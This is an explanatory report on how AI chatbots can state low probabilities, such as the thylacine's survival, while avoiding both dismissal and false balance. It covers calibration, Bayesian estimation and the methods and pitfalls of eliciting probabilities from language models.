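# How AI chatbots can express low probability without dismissal or false balance

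## Calibration, dismissal and false balance

People often ask AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about things that are probably false but could be true, such as whether a rejected theory might be right or whether a mild symptom could point to a rare disease. A good answer has to convey a small probability, but it is easy to treat that probability as zero or to give it so much space that the question looks evenly balanced. Statisticians, psychologists and philosophers worked on parts of this problem long before chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary for it comes from them.

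One example is the thylacine, or Tasmanian tiger, a striped, wolf-like marsupial. Hunters, encouraged by government bounties, wiped out most of the Tasmanian population, and the last captive animal died in a Hobart zoo on 7 September 1936. People still report seeing thylacines, but according to Live Science's *Tasmanian tigers discovered in Indigenous rock art in Australia*, nobody has ever verified a claim that the species survives.

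Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any thylacines are left. A dismissive answer would be "No, the thylacine died out in 1936 and the sightings are nonsense." A falsely balanced answer would be "Scientists are divided. Some say the thylacine is extinct, and others say it still roams the Tasmanian wilderness." A calibrated answer would be "Almost certainly not. There is a small chance, a few per cent at the very most, that some survive in the remote south-west, but years of camera-trapping across Tasmania have found none."

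### The terms

A credence is the probability that a person or system assigns to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Philosophers usually use the word to mean a degree of belief, which raises the question of whether software believes anything. Höltgen (2026) argues in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* that every probability is the output of a prediction method, which consists of a way to select features of a situation and a rule that turns them into a number. A doctor who looks up the cancer risk for women with a certain mutation uses such a method, and so does a computer model that forecasts rain. On that account, a chatbot's "about 5%" is also a prediction, and one can check it against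 the facts without settling what, if anything, the chatbot believes.

The thylacine either survives or it doesn't, but we can still put a probability on its survival because the number describes what we know. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a coin that is flipped and covered before anyone looks. The coin already shows heads or tails, but ½ is the right probability of heads for a person who cannot see it.

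An unlikely hypothesis is a claim whose probability, given the available evidence, is low but not zero. One example is that a fair coin will land heads five times running. The chance is 1 in 32, about 3%, and no expert objects to the hypothesis. A fringe claim is an unlikely hypothesis that nearly all relevant experts reject, such as the existence of the Loch Ness monster. The thylacine's survival is a borderline case. Barry Brook, an environmental scientist, led a 2023 study of the sighting records and said in the University of Tasmania's *New study reveals that the Tasmanian tiger might have survived to 1980s* that it allowed "a very small chance" of survival. But Brook thinks the animal is gone. He says "It's just not there" in Smithsonian magazine's *Extinct Tasmanian Tigers May Have Survived Longer Than Previously Thought*, citing the number of cameras now in the bush.

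Dismissal means treating a low probability as zero, or refusing to consider the hypothesis. In the standard account of how credences should change, a person who receives new evidence drops every possibility it rules out and multiplies the credences in the rest by a common factor, so a credence of zero stays at zero. Somebody who followed this rule from a starting credence of exactly zero could not come to believe in living thylacines even after seeing one in a cage. Statisticians sometimes use the name Cromwell's Law for the principle of admitting that one might be wrong, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Dismissal also tends to reject related claims that are more probable. For example, it is much likelier that a few wild thylacines outlived the captive one that died in 1936 than that some are alive today, but the dismissive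 answer above rejects both claims.

False balance means presenting views as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one of them. A true sentence can do this. "Some people think the thylacine survives, and others think it is extinct" is accurate, but it misleads by putting the two views side by side. A headline can also mislead. Live Science's *Long-extinct Tasmanian tiger may still be alive and prowling the wilderness* reported that the researchers behind Brook's study allowed only a "small chance" of survival, and that Andrew Pask, a thylacine geneticist at the University of Melbourne, saw no evidence to confirm any of the sightings, but someone who read only the headline would have thought the question was more open.

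### Four things an answer can confuse

The word "unlikely" describes only how probable a claim is. A user may also want to know how firm that estimate is, how far experts agree, and how much it would matter if the claim were true. These are often related, and readers can easily mistake a sentence about one for a sentence about another.

Two estimates can give the same probability but differ in firmness, or how easily new evidence would change them. If a coin from the bank is flipped and covered, the chance of heads is ½, and little short of looking at the result would change that much. If a suspected trickster supplies the coin, it might have two heads or two tails. With no clue which, the sensible credence is still ½, but seeing either face before the flip would change it to 0 or 1, so only the first estimate is firm. van der Bles and colleagues distinguish direct uncertainty, which concerns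 the fact itself, from indirect uncertainty, which concerns the quality of the underlying knowledge. There is plenty of indirect uncertainty about the thylacine. Australian Geographic gives the estimate from Brook's team as 5%, while *Estimating the extinction date of the thylacine with mixed certainty data* (Carlson, Bond and Burgio, 2018) gives odds of 1 in 60.9 trillion. Both figures support "very unlikely", but they are too far apart to support any particular number.

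Experts can agree on a probability that is nowhere near 0 or 1, as statisticians do when they say a fair coin has a one-in-two chance of landing heads. Even when experts agree that a claim is false, it isn't certainly false. Biologists knew the coelacanth, a large fish, only from fossils until living ones turned up. Bill Laurance, an ecologist who led a 2017 expedition that looked for thylacines in northern Queensland, cited the coelacanth and several other rediscovered species in Mongabay's *Study suggests Tasmanian tiger survived into the 21st century* (2021), and recommended a frame of mind "where you expect some surprises". His examples show that such errors happen but not how often, and Carlson and colleagues describe them as exceptional.

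Experts can also disagree about a method while agreeing on the conclusion. Brook and others objected to the 2018 calculation because it dismissed every sighting after 1937. In *Reevaluating sighting models and moving beyond them*, Carlson, Bond and Burgio (2018) conceded that some later sightings may have been valid, but stood by their conclusion that the thylacine is almost certainly extinct. Brook also thinks there are none left, as his remark about the cameras shows. A chatbot that summarized this exchange as "scientists disagree about whether the thylacine is extinct" would create a false balance, because the disagreement was about statistical models. Van der Bles and colleagues describe a confidence scale, from work on climate change, that combines the degree of expert agreement with the quality of the evidence. Combining them is often reasonable because they tend to increase or decrease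 together, but if an answer reports only the combined rating, the user can't tell which one is low.

Whether to act on a low probability also depends on the stakes. Höltgen gives the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and getting caught in the rain without it causes 3. If p is the probability of rain, the average annoyance is 1 − p with the umbrella and 3p without it, so the umbrella is worth taking whenever p is above 0.25. At 30%, rain is unlikely, but the person should still take the umbrella. If getting soaked caused 99 units of annoyance instead of 3, the threshold would fall to 1%. For the same reason, a symptom with a 1% chance of being something fatal can deserve a test, even though the chance is still only 1%. A chatbot should avoid making an outcome sound likely just because it would be serious.

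The opposite confusion also occurs, when "this is unlikely" comes across as "this is not worth any effort". How likely something is and whether it is worth pursuing are separate questions. Carlson and colleagues accept that a living thylacine would be a sensation, but they argue in their reply that the same cameras could go to species with better odds. They mention the Night Parrot, an Australian bird that nobody recorded between 1912 and 1979 and that people have seen only rarely since. Their argument is about where effort does the most good, which depends on both the probability and the stakes.

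### Calibration as a count

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. If a chatbot gives each of 100 claims a 5% probability, about 5 of them should prove true. Höltgen formally defines a set of predictions as calibrated when the probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. In this example, the probabilities add up to 100 × 0.05 = 5.

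Dismissal and false balance both become visible when a chatbot's answers to many claims are compared with how many of those claims are true. Suppose 100 claims each have a 5% chance of being true, and 5 of them are. A chatbot that dismisses all 100 implies that none are true, so 5 of its denials are wrong. One that presents them all as toss-ups implies that about 50 are true. The dismissive chatbot is still right 95 times in 100, which is probably why dismissal feels safe. No single answer is enough to reveal the error. If a thylacine were found alive tomorrow, that would not prove that 5% had been the wrong estimate, since some claims with a 5% chance of being true should turn out to be true.

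A matching total can still hide errors. Suppose a chatbot puts 50 claims at 0% and another 50 at 10%, so the expected number of true claims is again 5. If 5 claims prove true but all of them come from the 0% group, the total matches even though the chatbot was wrong about both groups. Forecasters therefore normally apply a stricter test, counting separately for each stated probability. Claims at 10% should come true about 10% of the time, and claims at 0% should never come true. From here on, "calibration" refers to this stricter standard.

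### Why calibration is not enough

A forecaster can pass the stricter test and still be of little use. The base rate of a kind of claim is how often claims of that kind turn out to be true, regardless of the evidence in any particular case. Suppose 50 of 1,000 unlikely-sounding claims are true, a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who gives every claim a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated, but nobody learns which claims deserve a second look. Another forecaster examines the evidence and gives 900 of the claims a 1% chance and the other 100 a 41% chance. If 9 of the first group and 41 of the second prove true, this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and the forecasts are far more useful because they show which claims deserve that second look.

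The point is an old one in statistics. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) traces it to work by Morris DeGroot, Stephen Fienberg and Philip Dawid from around 1980, who held that forecasts need a further quality, refinement, besides calibration. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give each quality its own score. Put all the claims that received the same stated probability into one bin, and let f be the share of claims in the bin that prove true. Then:

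- the calibration score is the average, over all claims, of (stated probability − f)²;
- the refinement score is the average, over all claims, of (outcome − f)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. Within a single bin this works out as f × (1 − f).

Lower calibration and refinement scores are better. The two forecasters above each have a calibration score of 0. The one who always says 5% has a refinement score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The one who sorted the claims has a refinement score of 0.9 × (0.01 × 0.99) + 0.1 × (0.41 × 0.59), or about 0.033.

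Foster and Hart give a starker example, in which it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry ones is calibrated, and so is one who says 50% every day. They add a third who says 75% on rainy days and 25% on dry ones. This forecaster is miscalibrated but separates wet days from dry ones perfectly, so anyone who kept a record of the results could correct the numbers afterwards by reading "75%" as "certain" and "25%" as "no chance". The constant 50% forecasts can't be improved this way because they never separated wet days from dry ones. Calibration also doesn't require expertise. Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee it in the long run whatever the weather does, using procedures that require no knowledge of weather.

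For a chatbot, the equivalent of "50% every day" is answering every odd question with "that's unlikely, but it can't be ruled out". If roughly 5% of those claims are true and people take the phrase to mean roughly 5%, the phrase is calibrated. But a user who asked about the thylacine, the Loch Ness monster and a Night Parrot in a place where someone saw one last year would get the same reply each time, and wouldn't learn which claim is more likely to be true. A useful answer has to depend on the evidence for the particular claim.

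A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to assign probabilities to the possible next pieces of a passage. It builds its answer by choosing one piece after another. Those probabilities apply to words, so a chatbot can produce a fluent, confident sentence about the thylacine whether or not anything in the process weighed the sightings against the camera-trap record. Readers usually see neither the sightings nor the record, so they can judge the sentence only by its wording.

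## How a small probability is estimated

Whether "almost certainly not" is a good answer about the thylacine depends on how probable its survival is, and somebody has to estimate that. The standard tool is Bayes' rule, which gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. The arithmetic is simplest with odds. A probability of 1% is the same as odds of 1 to 99, or one chance that the claim is true against 99 that it is false. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

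odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the odds that a large unknown animal lives in a certain lake are 1 to 100,000, and a sonar survey picks up an echo that is 20 times more probable if the animal exists than if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 100,000, or 1 to 5,000, a probability of about 0.02%. The echo is good evidence, but the animal is still very unlikely. An answer would mislead if it described only the echo or called the echo meaningless.

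The odds before the evidence usually come from a base rate, in this case how often lakes with a reputation for monsters turn out to contain one. Nobody knows that figure exactly, and any error in it carries through to the result. If the starting odds were 1 to 10,000, the echo would raise them to 1 to 500. For claims like this, the best anyone can do is often to get the number of zeros about right.

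### Evidence that looks stronger than it is

Choosing the evidence after seeing it can easily exaggerate a likelihood ratio. Suppose a blood test gives an abnormal result in 1 healthy person in 20. If a doctor suspects a disease that always disturbs this test, and the result is abnormal, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Now suppose a user has the results of 60 such tests, notices an abnormal one, and asks a chatbot whether it points to some hidden illness. A healthy person has a 95% chance of at least one abnormal result in 60 (1 − 0.95⁶⁰, if the tests are independent), so even if a hidden illness always disturbed at least one test, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.05. People who argue for fringe claims often collect oddities in the same way, by going through hundreds of details of an event or a photograph and keeping the strange ones.

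Counting the same evidence more than once has a similar effect. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if nothing links the pieces of evidence except whether the hypothesis is true. Three independent echoes, each with a ratio of 20, would have a combined ratio of 8,000 and would raise the lake animal's probability to about 7%. But if one faulty sonar produced all three, the second and third echoes add almost no evidence, and the probability stays close to 0.02%.

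Eyewitness reports often share a cause too. Nick Mooney, a former wildlife manager who investigated thylacine sightings, told Mongabay that people were very likely to see a wallaby or another Tasmanian animal and imagine a thylacine. If a famous legend leads many people to make the same mistake, a hundred reports may be little better as evidence than ten. Carlson and colleagues go further and argue that so many sightings without definitive proof should make us more sceptical of each one. If people met thylacines that often, somebody would probably have a carcass or a clear photograph by now.

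### Why neither 0 nor 1% works as a default

Under Cromwell's rule, no claim should be given a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles it. Dennis Lindley, the statistician who named the rule, gave the example of the moon being made of green cheese. He accepted a probability as small as 1 in a million, since that would still let a person change their mind if astronauts came back with cheese. Someone who started at 1 in a million and then saw evidence a billion times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false would end with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the cheese.

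How small a claim's probability should be depends partly on how many rivals the claim has. Suppose 200 theories each name a different person as the sole culprit in an unsolved murder. At most one of them is right, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. If every odd claim got a minimum of 1%, the total would be at least 200%. Any lower minimum above zero would fail in the same way with enough theories.

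### Singling out one hypothesis

*Privileging The Hypothesis*, by Yudkowsky and Vladimir_Nesov on the discussion site LessWrong, describes a related mistake, which is to single out one hypothesis for attention without enough evidence to justify doing so. The standard example is a fatal stabbing in a town of a million people. The police have few or no clues, and a detective suggests considering one Mortimer Q. Snodgrass. With nothing to connect him to the crime, the chance that he did it is about 1 in a million. The police would need evidence that narrowed the field by a factor of 100,000 to get down to ten suspects, and only another factor of ten to get from ten to one, so the detective has skipped most of the work of finding the killer. If a witness then says that the killer had brown hair, and Mortimer is among the quarter of the town who do, his chance rises to only 4 in a million.

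A chatbot user who asks whether a headache could be a particular rare disease has picked one cause out of a great many. If they picked it because a close relative had the disease, that family history may be evidence for it, but if they had just watched a video about it, their asking doesn't make the disease more likely.

Describing a possibility in detail can also make it seem more probable. The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, found that people gave a hypothesis a higher probability when its description was "unpacked" into specific cases, and a lower one when the alternative was unpacked instead. For example, "thylacines survive in the south-western rainforest, the central highlands or the north-west" can't be more probable than "thylacines survive in Tasmania", which includes all three places, but it is likely to sound more probable. People's probabilities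 added up to 100% when they judged two possibilities that covered everything, but when a possibility was divided into several parts, the probabilities they gave to the parts added up to more than the one they gave to the whole. The effect was weaker when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, so one safeguard is to ask how many out of 1,000 similar claims would be true. Another is to describe the ordinary explanations (wallabies, dogs, hoaxes) in as much detail as the exciting one.

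### Doubt about the reasoning itself

An estimate can also be wrong because the argument behind it is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the calculation and its assumptions are sound. Let X be the claim and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

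Here P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The first term is then just under one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so the total is about one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

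A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had a good theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because two pieces of software used different units.

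Long arguments are especially likely to contain an error. One analysis put the risk that a particle collider would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year, but its argument had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the estimated risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number too small for any argument people have made to support reliably.

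### How people misuse this correction

The fact that scientists have been wrong before may add very little to the probability of a fringe claim. It is evidence about P(not A), which the formula multiplies by P(X | not A), and that second probability may be tiny. Suppose a study finds no animal in the lake, and there is a 10% chance that the study is worthless. If it is worthless, the probability that the animal exists returns to what it was before the study, 1 in 100,000, not to 50%. The possible flaw therefore adds 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million, to the probability that the animal exists.

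A fringe claim is also only one of many possibilities left open by a flaw in the accepted explanation. If archaeologists were wrong about how the Egyptians moved the blocks of a pyramid, the most likely explanation would be another ordinary way of moving blocks. Ord and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that their argument would forbid even dropping a pencil because nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do that, so disaster seems just as likely if the pencil isn't dropped.

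The correction also doesn't rule out very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that we could not run lotteries if we could not correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. Even if somebody has miscalculated the odds of a lottery, each ticket is still one of millions, so P(X | not A), the chance that it wins despite the miscalculation, is tiny as well.

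The correction also makes little difference unless the original estimate is extreme. Ord and colleagues say that it might change 10% to 10.001%, so it can't turn a 5% chance into a 20% one. Extremely high estimates come down for the same reason, including an enthusiast's 99.9999% certainty that a blurry video shows a thylacine. A small correction matters only when the stakes are high. Ord and colleagues think an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves further study, but the same extra chance of a house fire doesn't.

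### The thylacine estimates

The smallest published figure for the thylacine's survival is a good candidate for this correction. Carlson and colleagues collected records from 1900 to 2016 and kept the best one for each year. In 36 of the 38 years up to 1937, that record was either physical evidence, such as a captured animal, or a sighting that experts accepted. There were no records of either kind in the next 79 years. In their main model, confirmed records arrive at random, at a steady average rate, for as long as the species survives, and unconfirmed sightings are a separate process. Under this model, the data were 60.9 trillion times more probable if the thylacine had died out than if it was still alive.

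The figure of 1 in 60.9 trillion is a likelihood ratio. It becomes the probability that thylacines survive only if one starts by giving extinction and survival equal chances. The starting point hardly matters here, because someone who began 99% sure that thylacines were alive would still end with a probability of about 1 in 600 billion.

The assumption of a steady rate matters far more. If thylacines had lived until 2016 and confirmed records had kept coming at the same rate, the chance of all 36 falling in the first 38 of the 117 years would be (38/117)³⁶, or about 3 in 10¹⁸. The full model gives a less extreme number because it also allows for unconfirmed sightings and a range of extinction dates, but its estimate is low mainly because the last 79 years have no confirmed records. Those records could have become rarer for reasons other than extinction. The population had already crashed,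 and after the government protected the species in 1936, anyone who killed one had a reason to keep quiet. Caley and Barry (2014), in *Quantifying Extinction Probabilities from Sighting Records*, warn that the usual assumption of a constant or declining sighting rate can be hard to justify, although they were thinking mainly of invasive species, whose numbers can grow. Carlson and colleagues argue that fear of punishment in the 1930s can't explain the lack of proof in recent decades, when anyone who found a thylacine would have a strong incentive to show it. Their argument is a good reason to think survival very unlikely, but it can't justify odds in the trillions.

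Other versions of the calculation give different numbers. Vice's *There's a one in 1.6 trillion chance that Tasmanian tigers aren't extinct* attributes the figure in its title to the unreviewed draft, while Mongabay later attributed it to the published paper. The published supplement gives 1 in 112 trillion for Tasmania alone. The latest extinction date in the paper, 1956, comes from a simpler formula that uses only the last two accepted records, from 1936 and 1937. If experts had accepted one more record, from 1947, the same formula would have given an extinction date of 2137.

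Brook, Sleightholme and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving when (and where) the Thylacine went extinct*, instead gave each of 1,237 Tasmanian records from 1910 onwards a probability of being genuine. According to Jackson (2023), in *Researchers tentatively place Tasmanian tiger extinction in the late 1990s*, physical records counted as certain. An expert's sighting counted as 25% likely to be genuine, or 5% in a more cautious version, and anyone else's as 5% or 0.5%. Brook, Buettel and Jaric (2023) set out the method in *A fast re-sampling method for using reliability ratings of sightings*. It draws sets of records at random according to these ratings and estimates an extinction date from them. The whole record suggested extinction as late as the late 1980s to the early 2000s, with a small chance of survival. Physical specimens alone gave a date of 1941, almost the same as Carlson's 1940. The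 two teams therefore disagree mostly about how to treat the unconfirmed sightings.

The ratings matter a lot when there are hundreds of sightings. If 100 sightings each have an independent 5% chance of being genuine, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. At 0.5% each, the chance is 39%. But the sightings aren't independent, because if the last thylacine died in 1950, every later sighting is false. Giving a 2005 sighting a 5% chance of being genuine assumes at least a 5% chance that thylacines were alive in 2005, which is close to what the model is supposed to estimate. As evidence for the later dates, Jackson reports that some sightings formed clusters with closely matching descriptions, and that the number of reports stayed roughly constant from 1940 to 1999 and then fell substantially. A small population dying out would produce that pattern, but so would fading public interest.

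In the best-known sighting, in 1982, a park ranger named Hans Naarding reported watching a thylacine at close range at night. According to Mongabay, the consensus is that someone with his expertise could not have mistaken another animal for a thylacine, so he either saw one, made it up or was half dreaming. Smithsonian Magazine reported that other officials searched and found nothing. Even if he did see one, a thylacine alive more than forty years ago is only weak evidence that any are alive now.

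Brook told Mongabay in 2021 that the thylacine had about a 1 in 10 chance of still existing, and that another decade without a sighting or photograph would settle the question. Bayes' rule shows how the estimate would fall. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. If cameras had a 1 in 10 chance of missing a surviving population for ten years, a decade with no photograph would multiply those odds by about 1/10, giving 1 to 90, or roughly 1%.

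Neither study can be taken at face value, and methods of this kind can contradict one another. *Taxonomy and conservation of grassland earless dragons* reports that some extinction estimators indicated an Australian lizard was extinct, while others indicated from the same records that it was still alive. A reasonable way to combine the thylacine studies is to use the formula from Ord and colleagues. Carlson's figure is so small that the first term is negligible, so the result is roughly the chance that the model is badly wrong multiplied by the chance of survival if it is. A sceptic might put these at 1 in 5 and 1 in 200, which gives 0.1%. Someone more generous might put them at 1 in 2 and 1 in 20, which gives 2.5%. The 1 in 20 is half of Brook's 2021 figure because several more years have passed without a photograph. These inputs are judgments, and another careful person could change either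 result by a factor of two or three. But a range of roughly 0.1% to 2.5% is much easier to defend than 1 in 60.9 trillion, or than the 50% that "scientists are divided" suggests.

### Expert agreement as evidence

Most people who ask about a fringe claim, and most chatbots that answer, can't estimate its probability from the original data, so they have to rely on expert opinion. Bayes' rule applies to that too. Suppose almost all experts reject 95% of the false claims of a certain kind but only 5% of the true ones. Their rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 1/19, which would lower a claim's probability from 10% to about 0.6%. The ratio is this strong only because the experts would probably have noticed if the claim were true. If nobody has looked, or had the means to look, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

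Agreement also counts for less when everyone relies on the same source. Biologists believed for more than 30 years that humans had 48 chromosomes instead of 46, and textbooks that repeated the number provided no independent evidence for it. Ord and colleagues explain that separate arguments are worth more because a mistake in one doesn't invalidate the others. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for using separate arguments. One is that any tiny black holes would evaporate at once. Another is that if they didn't, and could swallow the Earth quickly, cosmic rays would already have created similar black holes that destroyed dense stars, but those stars still exist.

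The two teams' agreement that the thylacine is almost certainly gone carries some weight because they use different methods and argue with each other. But the teams are less independent than they look, because most of the sightings Carlson's team used came from a compilation by Stephen Sleightholme and Cameron Campbell, who both co-wrote Brook's 2023 study. The lack of camera-trap photographs is a more independent line of evidence. Expert agreement is not a reason to further lower a probability calculated from these studies if the experts formed their opinion by reading the same studies.

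## Where a chatbot's stated probability comes from

A chatbot can put the thylacine's survival at "about 1%" without doing any of the calculations above. The figure may come from an article in its training text, or it may just be the sort of number people give in answer to such questions. Researchers can get a probability from a language model by reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by asking it to state a number. These methods often give different results, and each has its own problems with small probabilities.

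### One question, three methods

Suppose a researcher asks a language model, "Are any thylacines alive today? Answer Yes or No." The model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If "No" gets 97%, "Yes" gets 1.5% and all other tokens together get 1.5%, the researcher can divide the figure for "Yes" by the total for "Yes" and "No", which gives 1.5 ÷ 98.5, or about 1.5%.

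That calculation ignores replies that begin with words like "Almost" or "Possibly", which in this example are as probable as "Yes". Wagner and Abend (2026) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that many different strings can express the same answer, and that it is unclear how to count a phrase such as "probably heads". An error of 1.5 points could double the estimate here, though it would hardly matter for a claim near 50%.

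Many commercial chatbots don't reveal their token probabilities, so researchers often ask the question repeatedly instead. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the simplest formula for this:

confidence in an answer = replies that give that answer ÷ all replies

If each reply has a 1.5% chance of being "Yes", there is a 22% chance that 100 replies will contain no "Yes" (0.985¹⁰⁰). With only 20 replies, the estimate can be 0% or 5% but nothing in between. A researcher would need about 300 replies without a "Yes" to be 95% confident that the chance of a "Yes" is below 1%.

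Even 300 replies may not be enough, because chatbots rarely choose tokens in exact proportion to their probabilities. A setting called temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely when it is below 1, and other settings remove unlikely tokens. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) ran two small models at a temperature of 0.6, with a rule that kept only the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 95%. In the thylacine example, that temperature alone would cut the chance of "Yes" from 1.5% to about 0.1%. The 95% rule would then remove "Yes", since "No" alone exceeds 95%, and the researcher would count 0% no matter how many replies they collected.

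Asking for a number avoids these problems. A user might ask, "What is the probability that any thylacines are alive today?", and the chatbot might reply "2%" or "0.3%". This is also the only one of the three methods whose result ordinary users see. But the digits are tokens too, so the number can change from one attempt to the next. When Jhang asked some questions twice, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and 2.3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. These averages cover probabilities of all sizes, and the differences may be smaller near zero, but a change of 2.3 points could more than double a 2% estimate.

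Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes token probabilities harder to interpret. Once the written reasoning has concluded that the thylacine is extinct, the model will almost always answer "No", even if the reasoning was weak. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the token probabilities of final answers were badly overconfident, and they gave this explanation. Asking the question repeatedly can get around the problem, because each attempt produces new reasoning that may reach a different conclusion.

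### Why the chance of saying "yes" is not a credence

A deeper objection to token probabilities is that they describe what a model will write, which may be quite different from how likely a claim is to be true. Wagner and Abend explain this with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time, and somebody asks a model how the next toss will land. Three different probabilities for "heads" would each be right for a different purpose:

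- If the model should continue the text as people would, the probability should match how often people write "heads" in such passages. That may have little to do with this coin.
- If the model should be right as often as possible, it should always answer "heads", with a token probability of 100%. It would then be right 70% of the time, while a model that answered "heads" on 70% of occasions would be right only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).
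- If the user wants to know about the coin itself, the model should answer "70%".

Likewise, if the chance that the thylacine survives is 1%, the most accurate one-word answer is always "No", so an ideal question-answering model would give "Yes" a token probability of zero. That would be the right policy for choosing a word, but anyone who read the zero as a credence would mistake it for dismissal. Token probabilities can also overstate a claim's likelihood, because people write about what interests them. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow. Similarly, news outlets report possible thylacine sightings but not the days without one.

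Training makes it even less clear what a token probability means. In the first stage, called pretraining, developers fit the model to a huge collection of text, so its probabilities approximate how often one token follows others. They then train it on examples of helpful replies, which shifts the probabilities towards the wording of those replies. Finally, they score whole replies and adjust the model to produce more of the high-scoring ones. Putting all the probability on the best reply would maximize the score, but developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its earlier version. None of these stages is designed to make the probability of "Yes" equal the probability that the claim is true.

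Wagner and Abend conclude that a model should state probabilities as part of its answer, unless developers train a separate system to estimate them. Their argument shows that a stated number is at least an answer to the right question, but not that it is accurate, and the evidence on accuracy is mixed. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than raw token probabilities, and another in which token-based methods were generally better. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found only a weak correlation between the two kinds of confidence, which varied widely between question sets. Xiong and colleagues measured how well each kind separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. In the comparison they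 highlight, methods that used only the model's text scored 0.522 and methods that used its internal probabilities scored 0.605, so neither was much use. The models tested were all older, and the studies mostly concern a model's confidence in its own answers to test questions, few of which resemble a question about a fringe claim.

### Round numbers, extreme values and totals that don't add up

Xiong and colleagues tested five models of the time, including GPT-4, and found that stated confidence mostly fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. The share of correct answers was much lower than the stated confidence. They suggest that the models may have been imitating how people talk about confidence.

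Rounding to multiples of 5 does little harm in the middle of the scale, where 60% and 62% lead to much the same decisions, but it removes most of the information near the ends. If a model can state 95% or 100% confidence that the thylacine is extinct, but nothing in between, it has to put the chance of survival at 5% or 0%. It could give either figure both for a claim with a 1 in 50 chance of being true and for one with a 1 in 5,000 chance.

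Newer models still often give probabilities near 0% or 100%. In seven of the set-ups that Jhang tested, between 14% and 42% of the probabilities were at most 5% or at least 95%, although the questions were about everyday scenes in which little is certain. In ProbCOPA, a test that Jhang also describes, 25 to 30 people rated the probability of each of 210 everyday inferences. Their ratings were spread across the scale, while eight reasoning models tended to give values near the two ends and rarely in the middle.

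A chatbot's stated 0% or 100% doesn't always express certainty in the Bayesian sense. In one of Jhang's examples, the small model Qwen3.5-4B went from 100% to 0% after a new sentence mentioned a "black and red" bottle, which didn't literally match the expected colours. Bayes' rule never allows a move away from 100%, so the original figure can't have expressed that kind of certainty. It is probably safer to read a chatbot's "0%" as "very low", but a user who takes it literally will think the chatbot has ruled the claim out.

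A chatbot's probabilities can also be inconsistent. The probability that thylacines survive and the probability that they don't should add up to 100%. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) measured how far such pairs were from that total. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the gap was 29.3 percentage points when probabilities were read from the first token of the answer and 12.2 points when the model stated them. The gap was 6.4 points for Jev, a model that outputs probabilities directly. Jev also tended to favor "yes" when asked about each option alone, so its probabilities for three options that covered every possibility added up to about 114%.

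A gap of 12 points is a minor problem for a claim near 50%, but it is far larger than most of the low probabilities this report covers. For example, a chatbot might give a 2% chance that the thylacine survives and an 86% chance that it is extinct. The chance of survival would then seem to be 2% or 14%, depending on which question the user asked.

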